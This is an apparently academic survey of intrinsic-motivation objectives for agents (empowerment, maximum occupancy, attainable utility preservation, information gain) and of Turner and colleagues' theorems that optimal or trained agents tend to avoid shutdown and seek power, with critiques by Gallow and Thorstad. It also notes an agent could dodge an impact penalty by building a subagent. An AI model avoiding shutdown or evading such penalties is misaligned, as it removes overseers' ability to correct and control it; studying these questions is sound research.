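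Inside the workshop, the agent could learn eight distinguishable skills, worth 3 bits. In any other room, all its skills would lead to the same result and be worth 0 bits. But an agent that starts in the corridor would learn to enter the other rooms as well as the workshop. In two steps it can reach any of eight panel positions or three other rooms, which makes 11 distinguishable outcomes. Its score is highest, at 3.46 bits, when it reaches each outcome equally often, so it would enter the workshop in 8 of 11 attempts and the off room in 1 of 11.

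So skill discovery can teach an agent to switch itself off as one of its skills. This is harmless in a simulator that restarts after every attempt, but a poor way to keep options open in a world without restarts. Gregor and colleagues also describe an agent whose long-term goal is to reach the state that offers the most skills. It must learn to control its surroundings at the same time, so it should aim for the state where it expects to have the most control after learning, which would be the workshop if it judged correctly.

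### Using an option measure as a brake

None of these objectives includes an outside task, and designers usually have one in mind. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, keep empowerment as the quantity to maximise and make the task a constraint:

max I(A;S′) subject to E[Q(s,A)] ≥ Q̄

Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes the action sequence a and acts optimally afterwards. The measure therefore counts only the options that still let the agent do its task to the standard Q̄. They argue that giving up some reward to keep more options can benefit an agent whose goals change often and unexpectedly.

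Alexander Turner and colleagues reversed the roles. In attainable utility preservation, which they proposed in 2019, the agent maximises its task reward but pays for any change in its ability to achieve other goals. Apart from a scaling factor, its reward is

R(s,a) − (λ/N) Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|

where R is the task reward and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Each Qᵢ gives the best expected return under one of N auxiliary reward functions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The auxiliary functions don't have to describe anything that people care about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random.

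In one of their grid worlds, the shortest route to the goal pushed a box into a corner, where nothing could move it again. An ordinary agent took that route, but the agent with the penalty took a longer one that left the box movable, even though its task reward did not depend on the box. In 2020 the group applied the method to much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules. With just one random auxiliary function, the agent avoided many side effects, with a modest drop in task performance.

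For the corridor, suppose there are 11 auxiliary goals, one for each outcome that the skill learner could distinguish. While the agent waits in the corridor, it can still achieve any of them. Entering the workshop rules out three, so the penalty is 3λ/11, ignoring discounting. Every other door rules out ten, for a penalty of 10λ/11. Without a task, the agent would pick the workshop because it has the smallest penalty of any door. If its task is to save electricity, it will enter the off room only if the reward there is more than 7λ/11 higher than in the workshop. These results depend on the choice of goals. If all the goals concerned the archive, the archive door would have the smallest penalty.

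The penalty uses an absolute value, so it penalises the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Suppose someone offers an agent in the archive a remote control for the workshop's panel. An empowerment maximiser would accept it. The remote would make eight more goals achievable, so an agent with the penalty would incur a penalty of 8λ/11 for accepting, and would decline unless the remote was valuable enough for its task. The method therefore discourages gaining control, which none of the other objectives does. But the penalty covers only the agent's own abilities. Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that an agent could get around it by building a second agent that acts on its behalf while its own abilities stay the same.

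The table compares the objectives on the points that decide which door an agent takes.

| Objective | Does randomness in the world count? | Must the agent use its options? | What it counts | Preferred room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | No | No | Outcomes | Workshop |
| Causal entropic force | Yes | No | Paths | Static room |
| Maximum occupancy, β = 0 | No | Yes | Actions | Any except the off room |
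| Maximum occupancy, β > 0 | Yes | Yes | Actions and next states | Static room |
| Skill discovery | No | Yes | Outcomes | All, but mostly the workshop |
| Attainable utility preservation | Only if it affects the chosen goals | No | Achievable goals | Workshop, with the 11 goals above |

### One notation for the family

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that empowerment, maximum occupancy and active inference share one principle, which is to keep something as varied as possible within a constraint. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent has built-in expectations about what it will sense, such as a normal body temperature, and acts both to fulfil them and to reduce its uncertainty.

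For a single step from a given state, empowerment is the largest value of H(S′) − H(S′|A). The first term rewards varied outcomes, and the second adds the constraint that the agent's actions must determine them. Maximum occupancy is αH(A) + βH(S′|A), which has no visible constraint. An active inference agent minimises the sum of risk (the gap between the observations it predicts and those it prefers) and ambiguity (the uncertainty about what it will observe in the states it expects to reach). Kiefer builds on an earlier result by Karl Friston and colleagues that empowerment is a special case of active inference in which all plans are equally risky. Causal entropic forces also belong to this family in their kicked version, where the noise no longer counts.

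The link between empowerment and maximum occupancy is weaker. Kiefer notes that a negative β approximates empowerment, because the agent then seeks varied actions with predictable results. With α at 1 and β at −1, the objective is H(A) − H(S′|A). This gives 3 bits in the workshop and zero in the static room, the same values as empowerment. But in the archive, once the agent has read the code, the formula gives 3 bits where empowerment is zero, because a random choice among eight buttons that do nothing still has 3 bits of entropy and the next state is certain. The two formulas differ by H(A) − H(S′), so they agree only where the outcomes are as varied as the actions. Kiefer also says that a negative β departs from the spirit of maximum occupancy.

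He also argues that maximum occupancy depends on a hidden constraint. Its agents avoid death because the model treats death as a state in which nothing varies. Physically, a dying body falls apart and its entropy rises, so an agent that really sought entropy should find death attractive. In the corridor example, suppose the equipment in the off room decays and produces eight equally likely patterns at every step. With α and β both at 1, the off room would then be worth 3 bits per step, as much as the workshop. With β at 0, it would still be worth nothing, because a dead agent makes no choices. Kiefer argues that counting only the agent's choices already assumes a boundary between the agent and its world, and that preserving this boundary is the hidden constraint.

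Objectives that share a form may lead to different behaviour. Kiefer gave little weight to earlier experiments that favoured maximum occupancy, partly because the agents in them could observe everything, which left active inference with no ambiguity to reduce. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* compares the two objectives in a 5 × 5 grid where food might or might not be present at two opposite corners, and an agent could find out only by going there. The researchers varied how randomly the active inference agent acted. At the setting where the two agents were about equally random and lived about equally long, the maximum occupancy agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, and the active inference agent 3.8 times. The active inference agent travelled between them less often than the maximum occupancy agent at every setting.

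The empowerment agent in this study also stayed near one food source, partly because it looked only five steps ahead and the sources were eight steps apart. The grid was tiny, and one of the study's two authors helped to devise maximum occupancy, but the result still suggests that the constraints affect behaviour more than the shared preference for entropy does. Attainable utility preservation falls outside Kiefer's scheme because its formula contains no entropy. It values an option by how much it would help with particular goals, so two states with equally many reachable outcomes can get very different scores.

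## The power-seeking theorems and how their measure differs from empowerment

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that agents with very different goals would have reasons to seek the same means. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this argument into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They kept the usual reinforcement learning setting and asked how often the best action for an agent with an ordinary reward is also the one that gives it more control. They call their measure of control POWER. An observer calculates it from the structure of the environment, and the agents in the theorems don't maximise it.

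### An average over goals

Turner and colleagues start from a view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In a Markov decision process, a goal is a reward function R. The optimal value V\*(s) under R is the largest discounted total reward that an agent starting in state s can expect. The average of this value over many reward functions shows how well placed the agent is for goals in general. With two adjustments, this becomes

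POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front converts the discounted total into an average per step. Without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1. If every future state gave a reward of 1, POWER would be exactly 1.

The result depends on which reward functions one averages over. A neutral choice is to draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

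In the paper's running example, the agent starts at a fork where it can go left, go right or enter a dead end it can never leave. The right branch leads to two states, and the agent can stay in either one or move between them. The left branch also leads to two states, but the agent can stay only in the lower one. It can visit the upper one but must return to the lower one on the next step.

In the dead end, the agent gets the same reward at every step whatever it does. That reward is a single uniform draw, so it averages 1/2. On the right, the agent can stay in the better of two states, whose reward is the larger of two uniform draws and averages 2/3. On the left, the agent can collect the upper state's reward only every other step, even when that state is the better one. The POWER of the lower left state is therefore (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

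More generally, an agent that can move to any of k states in one step and stay there has POWER k/(k + 1) under these rewards. In the workshop of the corridor example, the agent can hold the panel at the best of eight positions, so its POWER is 8/9. Its POWER is 1/2 in each of the other three rooms. The archive always shows one pattern and the off room stays in one state, so the agent gets a single reward draw in each. In the static room, it gets the average of eight draws, which also has an expected value of 1/2.

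A switched-off agent therefore has POWER of 1/2 rather than zero. The off room serves some goals well, and POWER includes those goals. With these rewards, an agent with no influence scores 1/2.

### What "most reward functions" means

Averaging over uniform rewards proves little, because POWER depends on the reward distribution. If one averages only over reward functions that give reward for staying in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER in the graph. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a claim that would hold for any starting distribution, and found one by swapping rewards between states.

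If a reward function gives a reward of 1 in each of the two states on the left and 0 elsewhere, the best choice is to go left. Swapping the rewards of matching states in the two branches makes going right the best choice. The same swap works for every reward function that favours the left, because the agent can do everything on the right that it could do on the left. Each of these functions therefore has its own partner that favours the right.

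The reverse does not hold. Suppose the upper right state gives a reward of 1, the upper left state gives 0.9 and the others give 0. A patient agent goes right, where it collects 1 at every step. If the upper left and upper right rewards are swapped, going left yields 1 every other step and going right yields 0.9 at every step, so the agent still goes right. Therefore, at least as many reward functions favour going right as favour going left.

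In the theorems, "most" means that, among all the ways of assigning a given list of rewards to the states, at least as many favour the right branch as favour the left. Turner and colleagues proved this for every list of rewards and every discount rate.

The proof requires the larger set of options to contain an exact copy of the smaller one, and few realistic environments meet this condition. A second theorem covers more environments, but only for an agent patient enough to care about nothing except its long-run average reward. The route doesn't affect that average, so we need to compare only the states or cycles in which the agent can remain indefinitely. If one region contains a copy of another region's cycles plus others, the agent ends up in the larger region under most assignments of reward.

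The main application of the theorems is shutdown, which many models represent as a single state that the agent can never leave. The agent could instead settle in many other states or cycles of states, and under most reward functions one of these is better than shutdown. Since the agent can't reach it after shutting down, the optimal policy is to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a player who turns away can still reach thousands of cycles. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to stay alive, although few of them resemble the game's actual score.

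In the corridor, suppose an extremely patient agent already knows the code in the archive, and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution. The agent can settle on one of eight panel positions in the workshop, on the archive's pattern or in the off room, or it can watch the static and receive the average of its rewards. The workshop is best for about 80% of reward functions. The off room is best for about 10%, including the one for an agent that only wants to save electricity.

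The theorems cover finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and agents that act perfectly. Turner and colleagues also note that irregular randomness can break the symmetry that the proofs need. They conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can get from either of two states to the other in one step, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. This bound is small for a patient agent, whose γ is close to 1, so large changes in its POWER come mostly from steps that it can't reverse.

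### Counting outcomes and valuing them

Empowerment and POWER give the four rooms the same ranking, with the workshop first and the other three tied. Turner (2022) nevertheless considered POWER the better measure in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, and an appendix to the original paper explains why.

One complaint about empowerment is that the researcher has to pick an arbitrary horizon. POWER instead uses the agent's own discount rate, which is at least a fact about the agent. This advantage is limited, because every cell of Klyubin and colleagues' maze has almost the same POWER for an extremely patient agent, just as every cell has the same 100-step empowerment.

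Empowerment may also fail to converge as the horizon grows. Suppose a tram leaves its depot for one of two stations and must return on the next step. Empowerment at the depot is 1 bit for odd horizons, when the tram can end at either station, and zero for even horizons, when it can only end at the depot. POWER at the depot, however, approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

The most serious complaint is that empowerment based on the state after n steps can miss an agent's control over the sequence of states it visits. Suppose an agent visits one of two intermediate states and then one of two final states. In one version its first choice also fixes the final state, while in the other it can choose the two independently. Empowerment is the same in both versions for every n, although the second gives the agent more control over the sequence. POWER is higher when the choices are independent. With independent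 uniform rewards, the best total over the two steps averages 1.33 in that version and 1.23 when the choices are tied.

Turner and colleagues suggest measuring the capacity between the agent's actions and the whole trajectory of states instead. Closed-loop empowerment that counts every observation does essentially this, and it gives 1 bit for the tied choices and 2 bits for the independent ones. Dividing it by the number of steps also removes the problem with the tram, because the result settles at half a bit per step. These two complaints therefore apply more to the original open-loop measure than to empowerment in general.

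A more basic difference remains after the repair. Empowerment counts the outcomes an agent can reliably bring about and tell apart, while POWER averages the value of the best available option. The table compares them for simple devices that the agent must set anew at every step, again with uniform rewards.

| Device | Empowerment per step | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way switch that always works | 1 bit | 0.67 |
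| Two-way switch that does the reverse one time in ten | 0.53 bits | 0.63 |
| Two-way switch that does the reverse half the time | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| Panel with 8 positions that always works | 3 bits | 0.89 |
| Panel with 16 positions that always works | 4 bits | 0.94 |
| Panel with 1,024 positions that obeys 30% of the time and otherwise picks at random | 2.13 bits | 0.65 |

Each doubling of the number of positions adds 1 bit of empowerment but less POWER than the last, because the best of eight random rewards is already close to the maximum. The switch that fails one time in ten loses almost half of its empowerment, but only a fifth of the amount by which its POWER exceeds the baseline of 0.5.

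The last row shows that the two measures can differ on which device gives more control. The erratic panel has over twice the empowerment of the reliable switch but slightly less POWER. An empowerment maximiser would choose the panel, while an agent with a typical uniform reward function can expect a little more reward from the switch. The POWER figures depend on the rewards being uniform. A wide choice would be worth far more if only one outcome in a thousand had any value.

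The measures also differ in what they treat as an outcome. Empowerment includes only what reaches the agent's sensors, while POWER includes every state that a reward function can reward differently from the others. In both cases, researchers have to decide which differences matter, by choosing the sensors for empowerment or the reward functions for POWER.

### More POWER can be a detour

Optimal agents do not seek POWER by definition, even though POWER is an average of optimal values. Turner and colleagues show this with a small example in a second appendix. An extremely patient agent can go first to a hub or to a shortcut. The hub gives access to three states in which the agent could settle. The shortcut gives access to only two of these, but more directly. The best of three uniform draws averages 3/4 and the best of two averages 2/3, so the hub has more POWER.

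But for two thirds of reward functions, the shortcut also reaches the best of the three states, and going through the hub would only waste time. Going to the hub is therefore optimal for just one third. The two results differ because POWER is an average of how much the agent can get, whereas a claim about most reward functions depends only on the number for which an action is optimal. A minority of reward functions under which the agent gains a lot from the hub can raise the hub's average without making it optimal for most of them.

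Turner and colleagues therefore need extra conditions to show that POWER-seeking tends to be optimal. Their result holds, for example, at a fork where the branches lead to entirely separate places to settle and one branch has a copy of everything the other has. They consider such forks reasonably common where actions are irreversible. A locked door fits this description, unlike a walk across an open field.

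### Imperfect agents and trained agents

Real AI systems are not perfect maximisers, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the counting argument does not require them to be. They simplify Pac-Man to three outcomes: a cherry, an apple and death by a ghost. If these are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible assignments. A maximiser survives under four of them, because death has the highest value in only two. An agent that picks the worst outcome also survives under four.

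The argument also applies to agents that don't always choose the best outcome. One such agent picks at random among all outcomes worth at least 3. It is certain to survive under two of the six assignments and survives half the time under the other four, so no assignment makes it more likely to die than to live. The theorem requires that rearranging the agent's parameters can redirect it from death to other outcomes, a property the paper calls retargetability. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that chooses death whatever the values are.

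Turner and Tadepalli also quantified "most". Suppose every setting that makes the agent choose death has n rearrangements that make it choose survival, and no two settings share a rearrangement. Then the agent chooses survival in at least n times as many settings as it chooses death. This proved a conjecture from the earlier paper. If going right leads to 500 times as many options as going left, right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

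The theorem implies that most assignments of rewards favour the larger set of whatever the rewards are attached to, but that set is not always the safer one. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent begins with five actions. Suppose that four are fatal and only climbing down the ladder keeps it alive. If its reward depends on its first action, most assignments lead it to die. If its reward depends on where it ends up, most assignments favour the ladder.

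How easily an agent can be retargeted also depends on the ability of its learning algorithm. DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of reward can direct it elsewhere. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores far better and is probably much easier to retarget. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will generally become more retargetable as they improve, because people want methods that can teach an agent many different tasks. If so, the tendency towards power would grow with capability.

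All these results treat the agent's goal as if someone had shuffled the rewards at random, but training is supposed to select a goal. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for this by considering all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

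Training doesn't determine the rewards of states the agent never visited, so those rewards can still be swapped between states. Suppose the agent enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Krakovna and Kramar assume that it collects the reward for shutdown only once, but can collect the reward of some other states repeatedly. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 0.05 at every step is worth 0.5 in total, so a single reward of 0.9 for shutdown is better. If the two rewards are swapped, carrying on is worth 9 and shutting down 0.05. If the shutdown reward can be swapped with those of n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training record avoid shutdown, not counting ties. For the workshop's eight positions, this would be at least eight in nine.

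Krakovna and Kramar state their assumptions, some of which are strong. The agent must learn a goal chosen at random from all those that fit its training. The new situation must have no path back to any state the agent saw in training. Finally, no reward may be negative. This matters because an agent facing a long series of penalties could have a good reason to shut down. In the model of Turner and colleagues, the shutdown state instead gives its reward forever, which makes shutdown more attractive to agents that value it.

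### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He first considers a single decision with no further choices after it. Given any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, so gaining resources or improving herself has no special advantage. He also lets Sia care about her own acts and not just their results, so if she loves calculating the digits of π, she might not want to stop to take over the world.

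When further choices follow, Gallow does find a bias. Suppose a different prize is on offer every day and the game ends when Sia takes one. With ten prizes, she has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day, because nine of the ten come later. But Gallow denies that this bias amounts to self-preservation. In another example, Sia can either take an option that keeps her alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six risk of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing leaves more choices open, so random desires tend to favour it.

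For similar reasons, Gallow doubts that Sia would tend to eliminate humanity. Agents force decisions on one another, so a world without people might leave her fewer choices. He adds that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone who has to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

Gallow's results are closer to the theorems than his conclusion suggests. The fork also involves later choices, and in both analyses random goals favour the branch with more of them. The roulette example works because the safe option ends all further choices, which makes it more like a dead end than ordinary survival. If Sia could stay safe and keep acting, the bias could easily be towards safety. Still, the example shows that keeping options open and surviving can require different choices, so predicting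 either requires looking at the actual decision.

Tarsney accepts part of the criticism but thinks it mainly shows a lack of support for convergence, rather than evidence against it. He faults the theorems for assuming that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards and for relying on particular kinds of environment. His own analysis, which allows any ranking of final outcomes and any finite decision tree, partly supports convergence.

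### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks whether the theorems support fears of catastrophe. To do so, they would have to show that agents want power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. The theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which an agent might do without trying to disempower humanity, for example to save the whales.

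This is a fair reading of the theorems, and Turner and colleagues themselves say that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. But in his dissertation, Turner predicted that most formal objectives would lead a highly intelligent AI to take over the world, which requires the additional premise that humans and the AI would compete for the same resources. The best reply to Thorstad on this point is the more modest claim that an agent has already taken some control from people if it stops them from switching it off, even if its goals are harmless.

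Thorstad's second objection is that the threat looks too easy to remove. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless internal states that the agent can never leave. It might count sheep there, with a separate state for each number. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this solves the problem, or a sensible agent would regard the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case one can no longer conclude much from the number of states.

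A defender can accept the second answer and count only differences that the agent's goals are likely to reflect. Turner and Tadepalli do something like this in part of their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge. They reward the agent for the kinds of item it holds, such as keys and swords, instead of giving each possible screen its own reward. Dreamland would then count as small, while a world with varied resources would still count as large. The drawback is that one now has to know something about the agent's goals.

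The workshop in the corridor has the same problem as Dreamland on a smaller scale, since nobody has an obvious reason to care which of eight positions a panel is in. The workshop scores 8/9 only because the calculation gives each position its own reward. Empowerment has the same weakness, since an agent whose sensors registered every number of sheep would have very high empowerment in Dreamland.

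Thorstad's third objection is to the shuffling itself, since an agent acts only on the values it actually has. He would help an old lady across the street and would never rob her. If we list many other crimes he could commit against her, most rearrangements of his values would favour some crime. But the longer list does not make him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. He expects training to shape the values of advanced AI in a similar way.

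Krakovna and Kramar offer the best available reply, since they shuffle only the rewards that training left open. But they assume that training leaves these rewards completely open, which Thorstad disputes. Someone who has learned not to rob people in one town, for example, will usually not rob them in the next. CoinRun shows that a learned goal can carry over to new situations in the wrong way, though Thorstad regards such examples as products of very simple systems. He also reports that the language model GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This shows that the model could recognise the problem when asked, but it is weaker evidence about what a capable agent would do. How learned values extend to new situations is an empirical question, and we can't settle it by counting reward functions.

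We cannot infer what an agent with one particular objective will do from a theorem about most reward functions, even if the theorem is flawless. Turner and colleagues say that their results apply to individual reward functions, but this means only that most rearrangements of any given function favour keeping options open, and the function itself may be an exception. The agent that wants to save electricity enters the off room, however many other goals favour the workshop. An empowerment maximiser enters the workshop, and we can predict this from its objective alone. The theorems do not cover expected information gain, because they are about reward functions that give each state a fixed reward, whereas the screen in the archive provides new information only the first time the agent looks at it.

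## Agents that seek information, and why learning is not control

The agent learns nothing from a second look at the archive's screen, so a score for learning must depend on what the agent already knows. Researchers usually give the agent a list of hypotheses about its world, each with a probability. After each observation, the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying each one by how likely its hypothesis made the observation and then rescaling the results to add up to one.

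### Expected information gain

Let T stand for the facts the agent is unsure about, a for a plan, and O for the observations the plan will yield. The plan's expected information gain is the mutual information between the facts and the observations:

I(T;O|a) = H(T) − H(T|O,a)

H(T) is the agent's uncertainty now, and H(T|O,a) is the uncertainty it expects to have afterwards. For the first look at the archive's screen, the difference is 3 − 0 = 3 bits. For every later look it is zero, because the agent has no uncertainty left.

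A trial often removes only part of an agent's uncertainty. Suppose the switch does the reverse of its setting one time in ten, and the agent doesn't know whether somebody has also swapped the labels "up" and "down". It considers both possibilities equally likely, so it has 1 bit of uncertainty. It sets the switch to "up" and the lamp lights. The agent is now 90% sure that the labels are right, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so it has gained 0.531 bits of information. The expected gain from a second trial is only 0.211 bits.

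The second trial may leave the agent less certain than before. There is an 18% chance that the lamp stays dark, in which case the two trials cancel out, the agent returns to even odds, and its uncertainty rises by 0.531 bits. Otherwise the lamp lights again and the uncertainty falls by 0.374 bits. Weighted by their probabilities, the two cases average to the gain of 0.211 bits. A single observation can increase an agent's uncertainty, but the expected gain is never negative.

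The figures 0.531 and 0.211 also came up when the agent knew the labels and the question was how much its setting determined the lamp. The two calculations have the same form. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIjs*, derives the expected information gain as

Σ p(t) Σ p(o|t,a) log₂ [p(o|t,a) / p(o|a)]

where the outer sum runs over the hypotheses t and the inner one over the possible observations o. The inner sum is large if a hypothesis predicts observations that the agent's beliefs as a whole make unlikely. A plan is therefore informative to the extent that the agent's hypotheses disagree about what it will lead to.

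The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm uses the same expression to calculate empowerment, with action sequences in place of hypotheses. Calculating empowerment means finding the best distribution of inputs to a fixed channel. When an agent seeks information, we can treat the unknown fact as the input and the agent as the receiver. The agent can choose the channel by choosing a plan, because different plans yield different observations. It can't choose the facts, so the inputs keep the probabilities that its beliefs assign to them.

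### The knowledge-seeking agent

The best-known agents of this kind are based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent. AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could simulate. It gives each environment a weight of 2 to the power −K, where K is the length of the shortest program that simulates it, so simpler environments get more weight. It then plans to maximize expected reward. No real computer can do this calculation exactly, but researchers can use the model to prove what an ideal learner would do.

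AIXI explores only as far as it expects exploration to increase its reward. Aslanides built a small example in which a simplified version of AIXI stood in the corner of a maze. It believed that the neighbouring cells were probably traps, where it would lose 5 points per step forever. It lost only 1 point per step by waiting, so it stayed in the corner for the whole run and never found out that the maze had no traps.

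Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) replaced the reward with the goal of exploring the world completely, so the agent needed no teacher. The early versions sought surprise, giving higher scores to observations they had considered less likely. One of them, which Aslanides calls the Shannon agent, scores an observation by −log p(o), where p(o) is the probability the agent gave it beforehand. Another, the Square agent, uses −p(o).

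In a deterministic world, an agent can be unsure about what it will see only because it is unsure about the facts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that seeking entropy, or expected surprise, is then the same objective as seeking information. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both kinds of agent approach optimal behaviour in every deterministic computable environment. The two objectives differ in the static room, where the agent is surprised by every pattern but learns nothing from it.

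Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, therefore defined an agent that maximises expected information gain instead. They proved that it does not treat noise as information and that it avoids actions leading to traps it can't escape. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, whereas AIXI is guaranteed to learn only how much reward its own policy will bring.

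The change also limits the total score. An agent that begins with 3 bits of uncertainty can't expect to gain more than 3 bits, however long it runs, while one that seeks surprise can collect 3 bits per step from the static forever. With a rich enough set of hypotheses, the agent may never reach full certainty. One such hypothesis, from Aslanides, is that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No observation before that day can rule it out, and afterwards the same hypothesis can be restated with a later date.

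Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent normally pursues reward, but switches to gathering information for a while whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold.

### What the agents did in a maze

Aslanides wrote software that runs these agents in a web browser and compared them in a 10 × 10 maze. One cell contained a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. The agents planned six steps ahead and simulated 600 futures for each decision. The table shows the share of reachable cells each agent had visited after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs.

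| What the agent scores | Unsure about every cell | Unsure only about the dispenser's location |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 98.8% | 77.2% |
| Surprise (Square) | 86.9% | 66.2% |
| Surprise (Shannon) | 72.7% | 65.9% |

In the first column, an agent had separate beliefs about each cell, so it could learn something from every new cell. In the second, it knew the layout and had only to learn which cell held the dispenser. Once the information-seeking agent had found the dispenser, every action had a value of zero, and the agent wandered at random. The two surprise-seeking agents stayed on the dispenser because its irregular rewards were the only unpredictable thing left in the maze. In another test, Aslanides put a source of random signals next to the starting cell. Both surprise-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched it, while the information-seeking agent explored as usual.

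Factors other than the objectives also affected the figures. Results in the second column varied widely between runs, and some of the information-seeking agent's lead there came from its random wandering. The Shannon agent was also at a disadvantage because −log p(o) has no upper limit, which Aslanides suspects made the planner pursue extremely unlikely events. Strangely, both surprise-seeking agents also collected more reward than an agent built to maximise it. The only noisy cell was also the only rewarding one, so they had a reason to stay there, but this doesn't explain how they collected more than the reward-maximising agent. Aslanides considered a bug unlikely but had no better explanation.

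The difference between the columns shows how much an agent's information-seeking depends on its hypotheses. The maze was the same in both cases, but an agent with only one open question had little reason to look around. Likewise, the static room offers nothing to learn only because the agent already knows the odds. An agent that suspected the bits were slightly biased would gain some information by watching them.

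### Control, learning and noise

Before an agent acts, its future sensor readings may be uncertain because it has not chosen its action, because it does not know some fact about the world, or because the world is random. A short derivation separates these three sources of uncertainty.

Let A be the agent's action, or its whole plan, and suppose it picks A at random, independently of the unknown facts T. At first the uncertainty about the outcome is H(O). Learning the action reduces it to H(O|A), a reduction of I(A;O). Learning the facts as well reduces it further to H(O|A,T), and this second reduction is I(T;O|A). What then remains is randomness that neither the action nor the facts explain. Adding up the parts gives

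H(O) = I(A;O) + I(T;O|A) + H(O|A,T)

or, in words, uncertainty about the outcome = control + learning + noise.

This is the chain rule of information theory, which holds for any three quantities. The independence of A and T justifies the names. Suppose instead that the agent has already been told the code in the archive and presses the button with the matching number. An observer who doesn't know the code can then predict the screen from the button, so I(A;O) is 3 bits, although the button does nothing.

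The next table applies the equation to the four rooms, assuming the agent presses one of the eight buttons at random. It also includes the faulty switch, which the agent sets to "up" or "down" equally often. All figures are in bits.

| Situation | Uncertainty | Control | Learning | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Archive, first look | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Archive, later looks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
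| Static room | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Off room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty switch, labels known | 1 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Faulty switch, labels perhaps swapped | 1 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.469 |

The 3 bits are all control in the workshop, all learning in the archive and all noise in the static room. The last two rows have the same switch. While the agent doesn't know the switch's labels, its choice of setting doesn't help to predict the lamp, so the predictable 0.531 bits all count as learning. Once it knows the labels, those bits count as control.

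Empowerment is the largest value the control term can take under any distribution of actions. The learning term is the expected information gain, averaged over the actions the agent might take. The surprise an agent expects from a given action, H(O|a), combines learning and noise, so the Shannon agent can't tell the archive from the static room on its first visit.

A single reading of a panel with eight patterns can contain at most 3 bits, so control and learning have to share those bits. Suppose the workshop had a ninth button that displayed an unknown three-bit code on the panel. If the agent presses it with probability q and otherwise picks one of the other eight at random, the control term is 3(1 − q) bits and the learning term is 3q bits, because a press that reveals the code can't also set the panel. The workshop's empowerment is still 3 bits, because the agent could use the first eight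 buttons, and the expected information gain from pressing the ninth is also 3 bits.

*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) expresses expected information gain and empowerment in a common notation. It describes an agent's beliefs as a single set of probabilities over its future sensor readings S, the hidden states of its environment and the unknown parameters Θ, for every sequence of actions. The expected information gain of a plan a is I(S;Θ|a). The empowerment that follows from a plan is the maximum of I(A;S|a) over the distribution of the later actions A. An agent could therefore calculate both from the same model of its world. Active inference also includes expected information gain, as a term that its proponents call novelty.

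An agent that seeks information scores a plan by what it would learn while carrying it out, so it has to look at the screen, whereas an empowerment maximiser scores a plan by the control it would have afterwards.

The modeller also has to decide what counts as a parameter in such a model. The code in the archive never changes, so it fits naturally among the parameters. If the modeller treated it as a hidden state instead, reading it would have zero information gain under this formula, because the agent would learn nothing about Θ.

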